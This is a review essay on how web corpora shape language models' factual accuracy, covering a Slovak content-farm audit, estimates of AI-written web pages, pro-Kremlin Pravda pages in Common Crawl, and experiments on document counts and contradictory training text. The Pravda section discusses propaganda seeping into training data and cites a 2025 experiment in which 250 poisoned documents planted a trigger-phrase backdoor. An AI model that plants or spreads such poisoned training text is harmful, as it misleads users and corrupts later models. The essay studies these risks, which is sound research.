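The most detailed recent audit of a web corpus in a smaller language is *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026). It examined the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, a public collection of Common Crawl text in more than a thousand languages, all processed with a single pipeline. The researchers had a Claude model query the corpus, read up to 300 documents per run, and express each defect it found as a rule that ordinary software could apply to every document. A native speaker then labelled samples without knowing which rule had selected them.

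The largest defect was a content farm of machine-generated pages on free hosting services. It made up 5.3 percent of the documents and, because its pages are long, 12.3 percent of the words. It was almost absent before 2022 but supplied 39 percent of the Slovak documents from one crawl in early 2023. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 farm pages to be junk or not properly Slovak, compared with 2 of 25 random pages.

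The farm had passed FineWeb2's filters. Stricter settings for language and originality would not have helped, because 87 percent of the farm's documents would still have passed, compared with only 52 percent of the others. These filters select text that is clearly in Slovak and not copied from another page, which a language model can produce in any quantity.

Šuppa and colleagues' model also flagged a group of sites as machine translations. The native speaker found a defect in only one of 14 labelled pages, so the researchers marked the finding as unsupported. But the speaker was judging whether the pages were usable Slovak, and a fluent machine translation would pass that test, so the result doesn't show whether the pages were machine-translated.

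In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 898 factual questions to six models in ten languages and asked for closed-book answers. Their results complicate the view that a model knows less in a language simply because it has read less text in it.

| Model | English | Afrikaans | Chinese | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.7 percent | 47.3 percent | 27.6 percent | 26.1 percent |
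| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 percent | 54.1 percent | 40.1 percent | 42.2 percent |

The web has far more text in Chinese than in Afrikaans, yet both models did much better in Afrikaans. One likely reason is that Afrikaans spells most foreign names as English does, so a model can reuse what it learned from English pages. The questions also came from an English dataset and may favour subjects that Chinese sources rarely cover. The models are no longer current, but the pattern suggests that auditors should measure both the total text in a language and the number of pages that cover a given subject.

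### Old pages and AI-written pages

Some pages were accurate when written but have since become wrong. A corpus often mixes text of many ages. The Slovak documents, for instance, come from 96 crawls between 2013 and 2024. The date of a crawl shows only when the crawler visited a page, which may be years after anyone last edited it. Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that a model's knowledge of a subject often stops well before the cutoff date its developer announces, partly because new Common Crawl releases contain a lot of old text.

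The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. Only about 10 to 15 percent of the pages had a publication date in their code, so a developer cannot rely on these dates to sort a corpus by age.

Their results allow a rough estimate of how old the text is. An AI detector flagged 10 percent of all pages in the July 2026 crawl, but 35 percent of the pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If undated pages resemble dated ones, and almost none of the older pages are AI-written, then only about 29 percent of the crawl can date from after the release, and roughly 70 percent would be more than three and a half years old. The estimate is crude because sites that date their pages are probably not typical. An old page about the Roman Empire may still be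 accurate, but for questions about who holds an office or what something costs, a new crawl evidently contains many old answers.

Estimates of the AI-written share of web pages differ widely. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls and estimated that about 24 percent of pages across all languages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the preceding two years.

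Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' many mistakes. They measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, which contain almost no AI-written text, and missed detections on text known to be AI-written. The correction works best for English. The main detector wrongly flagged 28.5 percent of the old pages that mix English with another language, which is more than the 20.2 percent of such pages that the researchers now estimate to be AI-written. In other languages, it caught only 36 percent of the known AI-written examples, all of which came from models of around 2023. The estimate of 17 percent for pages without any English is therefore much less certain than the one for English.

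Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 percent of English-language pages are AI-written, more than three times the Pew figure from a month earlier. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector, but Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of readable text, which excludes about 42 percent of the archive. If the Pew sample included such pages and none of them were AI-written, the 32.8 percent would be equivalent to 19 percent of all pages, still well above Pew's figure of about 10 percent. The Pew team also set the detector to flag fewer pages and did not correct for the AI-written pages it missed. For the two results to agree, the detector would have to miss about half of all AI-written pages at that setting, which is quite possible. The higher estimate is probably more relevant to training, because very short pages contribute little text to a corpus.

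AI-written text can be accurate, and neither team checked any facts. But if many site owners ask the same chatbot, they may all publish the same mistake. Shared errors do more harm than scattered ones to a model that gives the most likely answer. Researchers also worry about model collapse, a gradual loss of quality when models train on the output of earlier models.

The growth in AI-written text is concentrated on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked web domains by their links and found AI-written text on 27.5 percent of pages in the lowest tier, which includes small businesses and local organisations, compared with 11.6 percent in the top tier. The two lowest tiers account for 79 percent of the increase since 2021. Sites like these are probably the only source for many sparse facts. The share was around 6 percent on government and university sites, so council minutes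 are less likely to contain AI-written text than a local club's website.

### From the archive to the model

Auditors can count deliberate falsehoods most easily when they already know who publishes them. In April 2026, the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab counted pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI tools to publish propaganda in enormous quantities. Chatbots that search the web have already repeated the network's claims. *Pravda in the pipeline*, the lab's study, examines how those claims could also reach chatbots more slowly, through training data. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a directory of its pages for crawlers to follow, which makes them easy to collect.

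A single crawl has about two billion pages, so the 40,000 Pravda pages are at most one in 50,000. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that they will almost certainly skew future models' answers on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. This could happen despite their small share, because a model's answer about an obscure laboratory depends mainly on pages about that laboratory. On a subject with little other coverage, 30 Pravda pages could outnumber everything else, so the forecast is plausible there. It is weakly supported for prominent subjects such as the causes of the war in Ukraine, where 30 pages would be a negligible minority. Testing it would require counts of the competing pages on each subject, which DFRLab doesn't give. DFRLab also cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, but those documents taught the model to produce gibberish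 after a trigger phrase, which is very different from changing what it states as fact.

Other methods cover more of the web. *CrediBench* (2025) uses the text of websites and the links between them to predict how credible each site is. Its training labels cover 662,000 domains, and its models classify 85 percent of domains correctly, compared with 56 percent for earlier methods. A site's rating is only indirect evidence of a single page's accuracy, since unreliable sites also publish true statements. Researchers testing corpus filters have instead counted the Common Crawl pages that support or refute particular claims.

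Even an exact count would describe only the archive, and most developers do not publish what remains of it after filtering. DFRLab therefore tried to find out what one model had been trained on. It used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because post-training can hide what a model has memorised. The researchers entered the opening of an article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. They could not test the Pravda network properly, because most of its articles appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends, so they used older material.

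| Material | In Common Crawl | Result of the completion test |
|---|---|---|
| RT article of January 2023 with a false claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Nearly word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site of the Russian Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No reproduction |
| Ordinary pages of Glassbridge, a network of firms that spread Chinese state media | Empty shells, because the text loads only in a browser | No reproduction |
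| Press release from a Chinese state broadcaster, distributed through a Glassbridge-linked channel | Readable text | Nearly word for word |

DFRLab correctly concludes from the second case that a page in the archive does not necessarily reach a model, but the test cannot show what happened to those 10,000 pages. Meta may have filtered them out. Or the model may have trained on each page only once and retained too little to recite it, which would fit the results of Chang and colleagues. Repetition made the RT article easier to retain, and other sites may also have carried copies.

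Reciting an article also does not mean that the model would give the article's claim as an answer. When a prompt opens in RT's style, the most likely continuation is more RT text, however the model would answer a direct question about the laboratories. DFRLab does not report asking such a question. The test can miss real influence too, because a model could learn the same false story from thousands of differently worded articles without memorizing any of them word for word.

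## Studies matching model answers to corpus contents

A model can fail to give a fact that its training corpus contains. To find out how much the corpus determines a model's answers, researchers ask the model factual questions, count the training documents from which it could have learned each answer, and check whether accuracy rises with the count. They can do this directly only for models whose training text is public, which excludes nearly all the leading ones.

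### Accuracy and document counts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran one of the first studies of this kind on web-scale text. They used entity linking, in which software finds the names of people, places and things in a text and matches each to a database entry. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. Searching for a particular sentence would have missed most statements of the fact, because pages word it in many ways.

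The software took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text. Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of open models, GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion parameters) and BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion), on trivia questions from TriviaQA and real search queries from Natural Questions. They counted documents in the Pile, GPT-Neo's training corpus, and in the English part of ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus.

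On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25 percent of questions with about 10 matching documents and more than 55 percent of those with about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. Larger models also did better. On questions with more than 100,000 matching documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. The pattern was the same on Natural Questions.

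The counts are only a rough measure of how many documents state a fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33 percent contained the answer, 27 percent contained something relevant but not enough, and the rest did not help. A count of 30 may therefore include only about 10 documents that state the fact. Still, counting documents that mention both names captures something that counting either name alone does not. The number of documents that mention Dante, or that mention Florence, also correlates with accuracy across all questions, but it no longer predicts accuracy among questions where the two names share fewer than five documents.

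The researchers dropped questions with no matching documents, since a count of zero probably meant that the software had misidentified a name. Their curve therefore starts at one document and does not cover facts missing from the corpus, which are the facts the singleton bound is based on.

### Deleting the documents

To check whether questions about obscure subjects are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people had answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. This makes it unlikely that the rare questions are confusing or badly written. Their answers could still be harder to guess, which this test can't rule out because people who can read the answer don't need to guess. A model that has learned only that Dante was an Italian poet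 has a fair chance of guessing that he was born in Florence, but would have a much worse chance if the answer were a village.

The researchers then tested the effect of the documents directly by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web corpus C4. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every matching document, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so deletion made little difference there.

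I would call this good evidence that the documents cause the accuracy, with one weakness.

 

The deletions removed about 30 percent of C4, so the second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30 percent, would have separated the effect of losing relevant documents from the effect of training less. The test also removes all of a fact's supporting documents at once, so it shows that a model needs some of them but not how much each additional one contributes.

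### The extrapolation and what overtook it

Kandpal and colleagues used their results to examine how models could learn rare facts. Adding more text of the same kind looked unpromising, because at 10 points per tenfold increase, five times as much text would add about 7 points. Adding different text looked little better, because largely the same facts are rare in each corpus. The rank correlation between the corpora's document counts, where 1 means an identical ordering, ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

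Increasing model size looked even less practical as a way to improve accuracy on rare facts. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 matching documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line to human accuracy implies a model with more than $10^{18}$ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, $10^{15}$, and its appendix notes that the answer varies with the model family and the test. The line fit the data very well, but the largest BLOOM model is only about 300 times the size of the smallest, which is weak support for extrapolating by a factor of millions.

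Retrieval worked much better. The researchers gave GPT-Neo models three Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by BM25, a standard keyword search method. Accuracy rose at every document count, and most for rare facts. The search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare fact, so retrieval reduced the dependence on frequency but did not eliminate it.

Later models have clearly done better than the extrapolation predicted, although the comparison is loose. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) described TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated, meaning that modern models score too high on them for the results to tell the models apart. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Elon Musk put the size of Grok 4, then one of the most knowledgeable models, at 3 trillion parameters. The extrapolation called for a model more than 300,000 times larger. Models could still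 miss a few rare questions on a saturated test, but the gap would be far smaller than the one Kandpal and colleagues projected.

The line accounted only for changes in model size. Kandpal and colleagues wrote that the largest models of their day trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas OLMo 2, an open model with only 32 billion parameters, trained on about 5 trillion. The older models also answered without reasoning first, and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly. No one has published a breakdown of how much each change contributed.

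### Closed-book scores on rare facts

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 to replace tests on which models already scored near the maximum. Its questions mostly concern obscure facts, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50 percent. Haas and colleagues later found wrong answers and heavy repetition in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. They cut it to 1,000 questions, keeping the ones hardest for leading models.

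They removed 809 questions because publishers of the source pages had used settings that restrict AI developers' use of their content. They later removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The finished test therefore covers rare facts with consistent, accessible sources and will miss most errors that come from contradictory data. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a similar limit, since Wikipedia must support every answer.

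On the cleaned test, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55 percent of questions right and 44 percent wrong. GPT-5 got 51 percent right and 44 percent wrong. Claude Opus 4 declined most questions, and got 19 percent right and 16 percent wrong. With search tools, models scored almost perfectly, so the answers were available on the web and the failures came from the models' stored knowledge.

AA-Omniscience gives a longer record. Jackson and colleagues drew its questions from authoritative academic and industry sources and aimed for facts that only an expert would know. The table combines their 2025 results with three later leaderboards from Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on one, Claude Fable 5.1 on another and Claude Fable 5.2 on the current one. The figures for false answers are calculated from the published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate.

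| Model | Correct | False | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, correct answers doubled and false answers fell by three quarters, while the share of questions that the model declined or got partly right barely changed. The most accurate models make fewer errors mainly because they have stored more facts. They are still not very good at identifying questions they can't answer correctly. Some developers have focused on this instead, and Gemini 4 Argon matches Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate.

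The rise doesn't come from an easier test. The last row uses version 1.1, on which models' net scores were on average 2 points lower than on the original (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That version also dropped the questions that had been public, so a model can't have gained by memorising them. Extra reasoning explains little of the latest score, since Claude Fable 5.2 gets 77 percent at its "high" effort setting and 79 percent at the maximum.

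Accuracy can also rise because a model guesses more. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, which leaves its net score slightly lower.

Even strong models remain relatively weak on rare knowledge. On HLE-Diamond, a difficult exam split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 percent on the reasoning half in October 2026, but 58 and 50 percent on the knowledge half. The halves may not be equally difficult, so the gap is only suggestive. Small models fail on much more basic questions. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested three open base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of questions with many obscure subjects, and the models answered only 13 to 24 percent correctly. The correct answer was among a model's top few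 candidates for 32 to 49 percent of questions, which suggests that the models often ranked more common answers above the rare correct one.

### Association in place of knowledge

A model trained on text that often mentions two names together may link them without learning how they are related. Dante, for example, was born in Florence and died in Ravenna. If far more pages mention him with Florence than with Ravenna, a model that relies on association will name Florence for both, which is correct for his birthplace but wrong for his place of death.

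Elazar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's "Factual" Predictions*, tried to measure how much models rely on such associations, without retraining any models. They set out which factors they assumed to influence both the counts and the answers, then compared cases that were alike in those factors but differed in how often the names or phrases occurred together. They found that these co-occurrence counts affect a model's predictions, and concluded that models partly rely on shallow shortcuts. The method takes much less compute than retraining, but its estimates are causal only if the researchers have accounted for every important common cause. Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents and trained a new model, which requires a weaker assumption.

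*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He et al., 2025) used the OLMo models and their public training text to compare facts stated in two directions. The models recognised a fact more reliably when its subject was common in the training text and its object rare than when the order was reversed, although the two statements are logically equivalent. How often the subject and object appear together can't explain the difference, because that count is the same in both directions.

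Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tracked how much models relied on the shortcut of picking the more frequently mentioned name as training progressed. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The OLMo 2 corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model using this shortcut gets the answer wrong. At each stage of training, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the language model's choices from which name had appeared more often so far, which came first in the question, and which answer was true. They then removed each factor in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became.

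The researchers first trained 163-million-parameter models from scratch on web text mixed with different amounts of correctly solved comparisons. Early in training, every model picked the more frequent name, but their later behavior depended on how many solved comparisons the training data contained.

| Share of solved comparisons in the training text | Course of training after the early frequency phase |
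|---|---|
| None or 0.01 percent | The model settles on a position in the question and never learns the task |
| 0.1 percent | The model goes through a position phase, then starts to choose correctly |
| 1 percent | The model goes straight to choosing correctly |

When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared in the text, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. This is direct evidence that unequal coverage produces the shortcut, at least in very small models. Even late in training, models trained on the natural, unequal frequencies were more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

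The same order appeared in the OLMo 2 models, which were trained only on natural text. The researchers tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of comparison, each asked in both directions, such as which country is larger and which is smaller. At the earliest public checkpoint, frequency best explained the model's choices in 15 of the 18 cases. These included 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models eventually learned to compare country areas correctly, but the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never did.

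Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have causal evidence only for the smallest models. Even for those models, balancing the countries meant choosing different passages, perhaps fewer about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar, and the change of subject could itself have affected the results. The study also concerns comparisons, which require a model to combine two facts, so its three phases may not apply to simple recall.

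### Popular misconceptions

A claim's frequency helps a model when most pages are right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test cases where many people believe something false. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that they pass through your digestive system, and a typical imitative falsehood is that watermelons grow in your stomach.

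The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tested them on the largest GPT-3 model. They discarded the questions it consistently got right, which left 437, then wrote 380 similar ones without testing them first. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed, and they scored separately whether the answer was informative.

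The best model was truthful on 58 percent of questions, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, the opposite of the usual pattern. In the GPT-Neo family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Larger models did better on similarly worded trivia questions that involved no misconception. This supports the explanation that they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly, and makes it less likely that they struggled with the style of question in general.

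The trend did not last, partly because pretraining improved. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compared two DeepMind models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 29.5 percent without examples. Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters but more than four times as much training text, scored 43.6 percent. Ten worked examples in the prompt raised Chinchilla's score to 66.7 percent. Such examples add little knowledge relevant to the other questions, so the model must already have stored many of the true answers. This fits the idea that a model matches frequencies within each kind of text, and that a prompt of accurate answers makes it more likely to continue with another accurate answer.

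OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The large improvement came after training on human feedback. Post-training can therefore suppress a misconception to which the base model still assigns a high probability. This is easier for famous myths, which developers know about, than for an obscure error that several pages share.

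TruthfulQA has serious flaws as a measure of current models. Selecting questions that GPT-3 got wrong made the largest GPT-3 look worse, but this can't fully explain why larger models scored lower, because GPT-Neo showed the same trend. The questions have also been on the web since 2021, so later models may have trained on them. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that simple rules based on the wording of the options could score 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version without using the question. Lin, Evans and a co-author then released a version with two options per question to make this harder. Haas and colleagues consider TruthfulQA saturated.

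Lin and colleagues chose questions they expected people to get wrong, but did not count how many pages in any corpus repeat each false answer and how many correct it. These need separate counts because many pages about a myth are written to debunk it. The models repeated popular misconceptions, most likely because they imitated their training data, but the test can't show what share of false pages is enough to mislead a model.

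### What document counts leave out

A related weakness is that Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention the question's subject and the correct answer, but not those that give a competing answer. Suppose 50 pages give an actor's correct birthplace and 200 give a wrong one. The method counts only the 50 correct pages, so if the model answers wrongly, the error appears to come from sparse data when it really comes from contradictory data. The method also counts a page as support if it names the correct town only to deny that the actor was born there.

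The count misses other relevant pages. The software can match "Alighieri" to Dante, but it may miss a page that calls him only "the author of the *Divine Comedy*". A model may also combine facts from two pages, neither of which mentions both names. For BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, the count includes only English pages. That omission may matter less than it seems, because Gaber and colleagues found that exposure in one language helps little in another.

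Besides appearing on more pages, popular subjects also differ from obscure ones in how people write about them. The wording is more varied, which makes facts easier to recall, and encyclopedias cover them more carefully. Sometimes popularity also points to the right answer. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithm of a country's area and the logarithm of how often the corpus mentions it, so choosing the country mentioned more often is a reasonable way to guess which is larger. A model that does this will appear to have learned more about well-covered countries.

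For commercial models, researchers have to estimate the counts. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from OpenWebText, a public corpus collected in a similar way, and put the results in an appendix because of the uncertainty. Others have used the popularity of Wikipedia pages as a stand-in. Counts from different public corpora agree closely, which gives some support to both methods. But Kandpal and colleagues measured that agreement on TriviaQA, where most questions have between 100 and 100,000 matching documents. The counts probably agree much less for facts that appear on only one or two pages, since a single filtering decision can determine whether a corpus includes the fact.

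## Training experiments with contradictory text

Some researchers write the training text themselves to isolate the effect of a contradiction. They decide how many documents give each version of a fact, train a model on the text, and check which version the model is more likely to produce. These experiments need a baseline because a model makes some errors even when its training text contains no contradictions.

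### Errors from consistent text

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, measured a baseline hallucination rate at Google DeepMind. A knowledge graph is a database in which each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. The researchers turned these facts into short strings and trained models of 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters only on those strings. They then gave each model a subject and a relation, and counted its answer as a hallucination if the training data did not list that object for the pair, so a fact repeated from the training data never counted as an error.

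For a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training both lowered the hallucination rate. But the largest, longest-trained model still gave false answers about 5 percent of the time on a set of 6.5 million facts, all of which had appeared many times in its training. Models needed at least 20 passes through the data to approach their lowest rate, whereas developers usually train on web text for one pass or a few. Reaching 5 percent also required a model about ten times larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla research recommends for that amount of text. For a model of a given size, adding facts raised the error rate, because the model had to memorise most of them separately.

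When the model always chose its most likely answer instead of sampling, the rate fell from 5 percent to about 1.5 percent, but the model gave fewer of the correct answers to questions with several, such as the names of the tracks on an album. On facts missing from the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time, and very long training eventually increased these errors.

These rates are probably too high for well-known facts in a real corpus, where the same fact appears on many pages in different words. In the knowledge-graph data, each fact has one wording and appears once per pass. The result still means that a wrong answer is not enough to show that contradictory text caused the error. Researchers have to compare the model with one trained on consistent text, or work out in advance what a model with no preference between the versions would do.

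### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested whether models prefer the truth when correct and incorrect text are equally common. The main corpus contains 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Mathematics is convenient because software can check every answer and list all the errors the corpus generator could make.

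One problem is to simplify $3(2x+5) - 4x$. The correct solution expands this to $6x + 15 - 4x$ and ends with $2x + 15$. In a corpus with random errors, one step goes wrong unpredictably, so the solution might end with $2x + 11$. In a corpus with coherent errors, the solutions to all problems of the same type contain the same error. For example, they might follow the false rule that $a(b+c)$ equals $ab + c$, which turns $3(2x+5)$ into $6x + 5$.

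With random errors, the usual comparison of the correct solution with a single incorrect one is misleading. Suppose that a problem has ten possible errors, all equally common. A model that only matches frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct answer then beats any single error on every problem, although the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that the generator could produce:

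$$\text{correct share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_j P(\text{error}_j)}.$$

A frequency-matching model scores exactly 50 percent on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

The models favoured the truth over random errors only modestly. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against random errors was 59.0 percent, and a second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, gave 59.4 percent. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only one error, its share rose to 77.6 percent, and it had the higher probability on 87.4 percent of problems. Measured from 50 percent, these last two figures overstate the preference three- to fourfold.

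The evidence for smaller models is mixed. Their correct share was below 50 percent on the main corpus, but on the second corpus a preference for the truth appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters. A share below 50 percent does not necessarily mean a model favours errors, because a model that has not learned the mathematics also spreads its probability over wrong answers. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters had a correct share of only 64 percent after training on correct solutions alone.

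The models showed no preference for the truth over coherent errors at any size. Their correct share on the main corpus was 43.5 to 48.8 percent, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The one exception was a separate test with a different kind of false rule, in which the correct share was 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters. It is still unclear which property of that rule made the difference.

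The contrast also appeared when the models wrote out solutions by always choosing the most likely next token. Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8 percent of problems after training with random errors, but 35.5 percent after training with coherent ones. Most of this gap could exist without any preference for the truth, because scattered errors harm a model that gives its most likely answer much less than a shared error does.

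When the training data contained four different random errors for every correct solution, the models still gave correct solutions 36 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent that frequency matching predicts. The figure was 31 percent when Krestnikov used only problems whose correct and incorrect solutions had the same length.

Coherent errors were much more harmful once they were in the majority. Krestnikov varied their proportion in the training data of a model with 3.5 million parameters and compared each correct solution with its false counterpart. This comparison is fair for coherent errors because each problem has only one false solution.

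| Correct to false solutions in the corpus | Problems on which the model favoured the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 53 percent |
| 40 to 60 | 72 percent |
| 30 to 70 | 85 percent |
| 20 to 80 | 90 percent |

These percentages are shares of problems, not the probabilities that the model gave to false answers. A model that matched the corpus frequencies exactly would favour the false solution on every problem once false solutions were in the majority, even at 51 percent. The small model's probabilities probably vary around the corpus proportions, so it still favours the true solution on some problems. A larger model might favour the majority solution more consistently, but nobody has run this test on one.

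### Errors that a model can predict

Errors that follow a coherent rule are shorter to describe than random errors, produce fewer different answers, and let a model predict which false answer will appear. To isolate predictability, Krestnikov built corpora in which each false answer is the correct number plus an offset. Three of them take the offset from the same table of ten entries, and the entry depends on one, two or three digits in the problem, depending on the corpus. A model can easily learn the rule based on one digit, but has more difficulty with two or three. In another corpus, the offset depends on all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned the rule.

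| How the corpus chooses the false answer | Correct share, 474 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 percent | 56.6 percent |
| By a rule using all the numbers | 54.8 percent | 54.6 percent |
| By a rule using three digits | 48.8 percent | Not tested |
| By a rule using two digits | 49.2 percent | Not tested |
| By a rule using one digit | 43.4 percent | 43.7 percent |
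| By one coherent false rule | 49.9 percent | 49.3 percent |
| No false answers in the corpus | 97.2 percent | 99.0 percent |

The correct answer thus had a small advantage only when the model could not predict the error. In the one-digit case, when Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the false answer that the rule selects, the correct one still received about 65 percent of the probability at 474 million parameters. Combined with the 43.4 percent in the table, this implies that the selected false answer received roughly 24 percent and that about a third of the probability went to false answers the rule would not have chosen. The model had therefore learned the rule only partly. The correct answer's share may have fallen because the model moved towards the false system or because it became less confident about the mathematics in general, and the saved results are not enough to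 tell which.

Krestnikov has also withdrawn three claims from the first version of the paper, which appeared in March 2026. The first was that the preference for truth grows steadily as the false system becomes more complicated to describe. The experiment meant to show this increased the number of competing false rules from one to ten. With ten rules, the correct solution beat a single false one on 90 percent of problems, but the correct share had fallen from 48 to 39 percent. The apparent preference came from splitting the false probability among more answers. The second claim was that models actively favour coherent errors over the truth, but this result turned out to reflect the length of the solutions. The third was that the preference against random errors exists at every model size. It therefore remains possible that models favour the truth because it compresses better, but the experiments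 did not measure this.

Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or according to one fixed scheme in which, for example, every mention of Vienna might become Prague. Models of up to 86 million parameters showed no preference for the original over the consistent replacement. The results for random replacement are uninformative because it could produce too many false paragraphs to list, and comparing the original with only one of them has the inflation problem described above.

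### Style and source

Real pages differ in style and origin as well as in their claims, and a model can use these differences to predict which version of a fact other pages will repeat. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of style with biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, including birth date, university and employer. The researchers presented each set in five texts, using a different style for each set, then continued training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on all the texts. Both versions were equally common, so a model unaffected by style would favour each about half the time.

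| Styles compared | Test statements on which the model favoured the first style's version |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9 percent |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8 percent |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7 percent |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5 percent |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3 percent |

The preference for newspapers over novels was strongest for birth dates, at 80 percent, and weakest for employers, at 55 percent. The preference was just as strong when the researchers phrased the test statements like a novel, so the model was not simply matching their style. Two Chinese models gave similar results in Chinese. In the Pythia family of open models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

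Li and colleagues suggest that a model learns to favour a style if texts in that style usually agree with the rest of its training data. To test this, they began some biographies with the name of an invented newspaper from one of two sets, A and B. For one group of people, additional neutral texts repeated the details from set A nine times as often as those from set B. For a second group, there was only one biography from each set and no further evidence. After training, the model favoured set A for the second group too. It also learned to distinguish two sources that differed only in whether an issue number was above or below 1,000.

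The same method changed the preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared when equal numbers of neutral texts supported the newspaper and novel versions, and it reversed when nine in ten supported the novels. This is good evidence that agreement with the majority can create or remove a preference for a style, but weaker evidence that real pretraining created the original preference this way, since the researchers did not repeat the experiment on a pretraining corpus. If their explanation is correct, style helps a model only as long as formal pages tend to be accurate. A model could then favor a false claim written in the style of a news agency over a correction on a discussion forum.

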